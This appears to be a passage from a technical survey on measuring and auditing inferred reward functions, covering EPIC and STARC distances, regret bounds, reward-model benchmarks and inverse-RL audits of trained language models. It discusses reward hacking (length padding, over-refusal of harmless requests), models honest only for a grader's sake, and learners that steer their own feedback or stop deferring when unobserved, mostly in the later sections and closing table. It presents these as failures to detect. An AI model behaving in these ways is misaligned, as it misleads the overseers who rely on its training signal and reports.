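Correlation ignores constants and positive scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

A small distance limits the regret of the policy that is best for the inferred reward:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

K measures coverage. The coverage distribution must give each transition at least 1/K of the probability that either reward's best policy gives it at any time step. The bound is loose. With K = 1, γ = 0.9 and a reward of norm 1, a distance of 0.1 allows a regret of 16, even though regret can't exceed 20 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. But the bound also holds in untested environments, as long as the coverage is adequate there.

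### Low average error and high regret

To show what happens without that coverage, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for the maze with the ball. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They used three sets of transitions to measure how far Mirage and two rewards learned by ordinary methods were from the true reward.

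| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The Mirage reward is almost indistinguishable from the true reward on an expert's moves, because experts never go near the spot where the two differ. A policy trained on Mirage goes straight to that spot. Only a mixture of expert and random moves exposed the problem, because the expert moves often took the ball around the wall and the random ones took it off the usual route.

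The same arithmetic applies to any average error. For a single choice, let π* be the truly best policy and $\hat\pi$ the best one by the inferred reward $\hat r$. The learner picks the wrong policy only if it misjudges the two policies by enough to reverse their order, so

$$\text{regret} \le E_{\pi^*}|\hat r - r| + E_{\hat\pi}|\hat r - r| \le 2K\, E_{\text{data}}|\hat r - r|,$$

where neither policy takes any action more than K times as often as it appears in the data.

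Suppose the trip planner fits a reward model to the walker's ratings of 1,000 trips, one of them along a canal towpath. The towpath is worth −40, but the model scores it at −10. If all its other scores are exact, its average error is 0.03 points. The planner chooses the towpath over the park path, which is worth −15, and the walker loses 25 points every morning. K is 1,000, so the bound allows a regret of up to 60. To guarantee a regret below 1, the average error would have to be under 0.0005. If a route never appears in the data, even an average error of zero can't guarantee that. RLHF often includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which tends to keep K down but also limits how much the model can improve.

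### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that remove one more irrelevant difference. If a step leads to either of two states with equal odds, paying 2 for one and 0 for the other is worth the same on average as paying 1 for both. One of their standard forms averages over next states and removes shaping at the same time, using the value $V^\pi$ of any fixed policy π:

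$$c(R)(s,a) = E_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

Dividing the result by its size removes the scale, and an ordinary distance then compares the two rewards. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Write J(π) for a policy's true average return. If the inferred reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\, d(R,\hat R)$$

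for some constant U. There is also a lower bound of the same form: some pair of policies always loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case regret, and any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC has neither property when regret is a share of what is at stake, because a reward can have a large norm even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same.

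In the walker example, π is a coin toss between the two routes, and the distance is straight-line distance, which here ranges from 0 to 2.

| Inferred value of scenery | Best route, bridge open | Best route, bridge shut | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (true) | Park | Road | 0 |
| 19 | Park | Road | 0.66 |
| 25 | Park | Park | 1.05 |

If the bridge were always open, all three distances would be zero. The learner that assumes a value of 19 never picks a wrong route, but its distance is 0.66 because the bound covers every pair of policies, not just the best ones. Suppose the bridge is shut on 60% of mornings. Always taking the path is then worth −21 and always taking the road is worth −20, but this learner scores the path at −17, so it would choose wrongly if it had to commit to one route permanently.

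Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The EPIC distance had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, compared with 0.856 for the matching STARC distance and 0.873 for STARC with a different norm. In larger problems, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimate can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90 when it should have been 0, although the method still ranked five rewards in the expected order.

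STARC depends on the transition probabilities, so two rewards that are close in one environment may be far apart in another. EPIC avoids this by comparing rewards even on impossible transitions, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is often inaccurate on transitions unlike those in its training data.

Both distances also need the true reward, or a stand-in for it. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to a large amount of human data. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, any other reward is at most ε further from the true reward than from the stand-in. But with real people, nobody can measure ε. They also suggest grouping rewards inferred by different methods, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be right. But a group's size is weak evidence if all the methods learned from the same mistaken people.

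### Asking about the cases where candidates disagree

Without a true reward, a builder can keep several candidates that fit the data about equally well, find the situations where they favor different behavior, and ask people about those. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) inferred a reward from a small language model trained to avoid toxic text, keeping a version from each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight versions separated toxic from harmless sentences about equally well, but some penalized toxicity more heavily and others gave larger bonuses for harmlessness. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest choosing whichever suits the task, or averaging them. The choice would be better informed if people judged the outputs whose scores differ most across the eight, such as a useful answer containing one rude word.

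The builder first needs to put the candidate rewards on a common scale, or equivalent rewards such as r and 3r + 7 will appear to disagree everywhere. The builder should then start with the cases where acting on the wrong candidate would do the most harm.

Asking only about situations where the candidate rewards disagree can't reveal an error that all the candidates share. If the builder left street lighting off the list of features, every candidate will agree about walks after dark, and the builder will never ask about them. The builder should therefore also ask about some new situations picked at random.

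### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers of language models mostly rely on held-out prediction. On a benchmark, a reward model scores several answers to each prompt, and its accuracy is how often it gives the highest score to the answer people preferred. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested whether this accuracy predicts how good a language model becomes when trained with the reward model. They trained each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times with each of 13 reward models, and measured the improvement with a separate reward model that stood in for the true reward.

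The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement, which would be 1 if both put the reward models in the same order, stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A modified score does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answers all score below the language model's current average, since training will move the model away from them anyway. Its correlation with improvement was somewhat higher but also stayed below 0.4.

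The theory in the same paper explains part of the gap. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the language model starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. When trained on these true values, the model first learns to give the mediocre answer and can stay stuck there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the language model reaches the best answer sooner, even though an accuracy test would count that score as an error. The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt, but a similar effect appeared when Shang and colleagues trained a real model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier, giving half marks for following either one could lead the model to learn only the easy one.

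Other studies also find that benchmark scores predict training results poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of personal preferences with results after reinforcement learning and found rank correlations of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, the highest for its own benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) predicted results well when a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, but for RLHF it also mattered whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model with 7 billion parameters raised scores largely by making answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.

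Accuracy tests also use pairs with a clear winner, so they don't test how a reward model scores two equally good answers. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), many popular reward models give such answers different scores, and training then optimizes for meaningless differences. Grouping the scores into a few levels reduced the problem. *R-Align* (2026) tests reward models that write out their reasons. When a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound, accuracy had a correlation of 0.947 with training results on one benchmark, far higher than when only the verdict counted. For now, the safest check is still to train a model on the reward and have someone who didn't help fit the reward judge the result.

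### Auditing trained models

Inverse reinforcement learning can also treat a trained model as the demonstrator and infer a reward that would explain its behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues tried this on two models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained against a toxicity detector. They fitted a reward that scored harmless sentences above toxic ones. It classified 84.2% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. When they used the fitted reward to train new models, the smaller one's chance of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same as with the original reward. But they had sorted the sentences into toxic and harmless beforehand, so the result doesn't show that the method would have revealed an aim nobody was looking for.

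Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from the standard account of RLHF, in which the trained model $\pi_E$ is the original model $\pi_0$ tilted towards higher reward. Turning that round gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

They trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer when it was mixed with four from the original model. In tests with five known reward models, the recovered reward had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true one and agreed with it on 84 to 88% of pairs. They then applied the stronger test by training new models on the recovered reward. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new models' answers to the originals 46 to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

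The next step splits the recovered score into many small features and looks for those that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of reward hacking, meaning answers that score well without being good. This flagged 22 features related to padding and length and 19 related to excessive caution. Penalising the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so it is of limited use against kinds nobody has anticipated, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge.

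Other audits try to produce a reward that people can read. The programs in Sapora and colleagues' work are the clearest case, because an inspector can check each line, for example to see whether a reward for setting a timer also depends on the number of hours. So far the programs cover games, simulated robots and phone apps, but not the aims of language models, and they work poorly when a state is a long list of numbers.

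Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use three weights from a psychological model of politeness: being informative, being kind, and appearing to care about both. They asked language models what a speaker would say about something like a friend's bad cake, and inferred the weights from the answers. Telling a model to be kind or informative shifted its weights as expected, though more sharply than the same instruction shifts people's. In open models, most of the change in weights during preference training happened in the first quarter. The inferred weights predicted held-out answers with half the error of random weights. This supports using the weights to summarize the answers, but the politeness model was built for people, and a language model could produce the same answers in another way.

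A recovered reward is useful for describing how training changed a model's behaviour on the prompts the auditor used, and it can give an early hint of what training on a flawed reward model has encouraged. It doesn't show that the model contains that reward or pursues it. The ambiguities that affect inferences about people apply here too, and the formula above would give a reward for any change in behaviour, even a change in mere habit. To find out whether a model is honest only for the grader's sake, an auditor needs an experiment that changes the model's beliefs, such as the one by Højmark and colleagues.

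### Failures, signs and tests

Each failure in the table can leave the held-out score looking good, so the signs come mostly from elsewhere.

| Failure | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards fit the recordings | Candidates agree on recorded cases and differ on new ones | Ask or watch the person where the candidates disagree |
| Shaping mixed into the reward | The policy fails after a change in what actions do | Train again in an altered environment |
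| A feature missing from the list | Errors cluster in one kind of situation, such as walks after dark | Compare errors across conditions that the features leave out |
| A person's false belief read as a preference | Behaviour changes once the person learns the fact | Tell the person and keep watching |
| A wrong model of how the person plans | Good predictions, but people reject the resulting plan | Train on the reward and show people the policy |
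| A wrong discount factor | Predictions fail when delays change | Offer the same choices with different delays |
| The true reward missing from the prior | Repeated refusals hardly move the estimate | Simulate a person whose reward the designer left out |
| Unjustified confidence, so the learner stops deferring | It acts without asking and is often wrong | Compare its confidence with its record on known rewards |
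| Silence read as approval | Confidence grows while nobody is watching | Remove the supervisor in simulation |
| A guess about unfamiliar ground | One firm score for something absent from the data | Add new terrain and compare several fitted rewards |
| A large error in a rare case | Low average error, but poor true return after training | Measure errors where the trained policy actually goes |
| Faulty feedback that the learner seeks out | The favourite option depends on a single source | Check the top-scoring options against an independent source |
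| Evaluators who see too little | Approval rises and correctness doesn't | Use tasks with known answers, or show evaluators the full record |
| A learner that steers its own feedback | Its choice of whom to ask depends on the answer it expects | Compare it with a learner that follows a fixed rule for asking |
| A reward model that scores well but trains badly | Answers get longer without getting better | Train a model on it and use a separate judge |
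| A model that seeks the grader's approval | Its honesty varies with what it believes the grader rewards | Give copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader |
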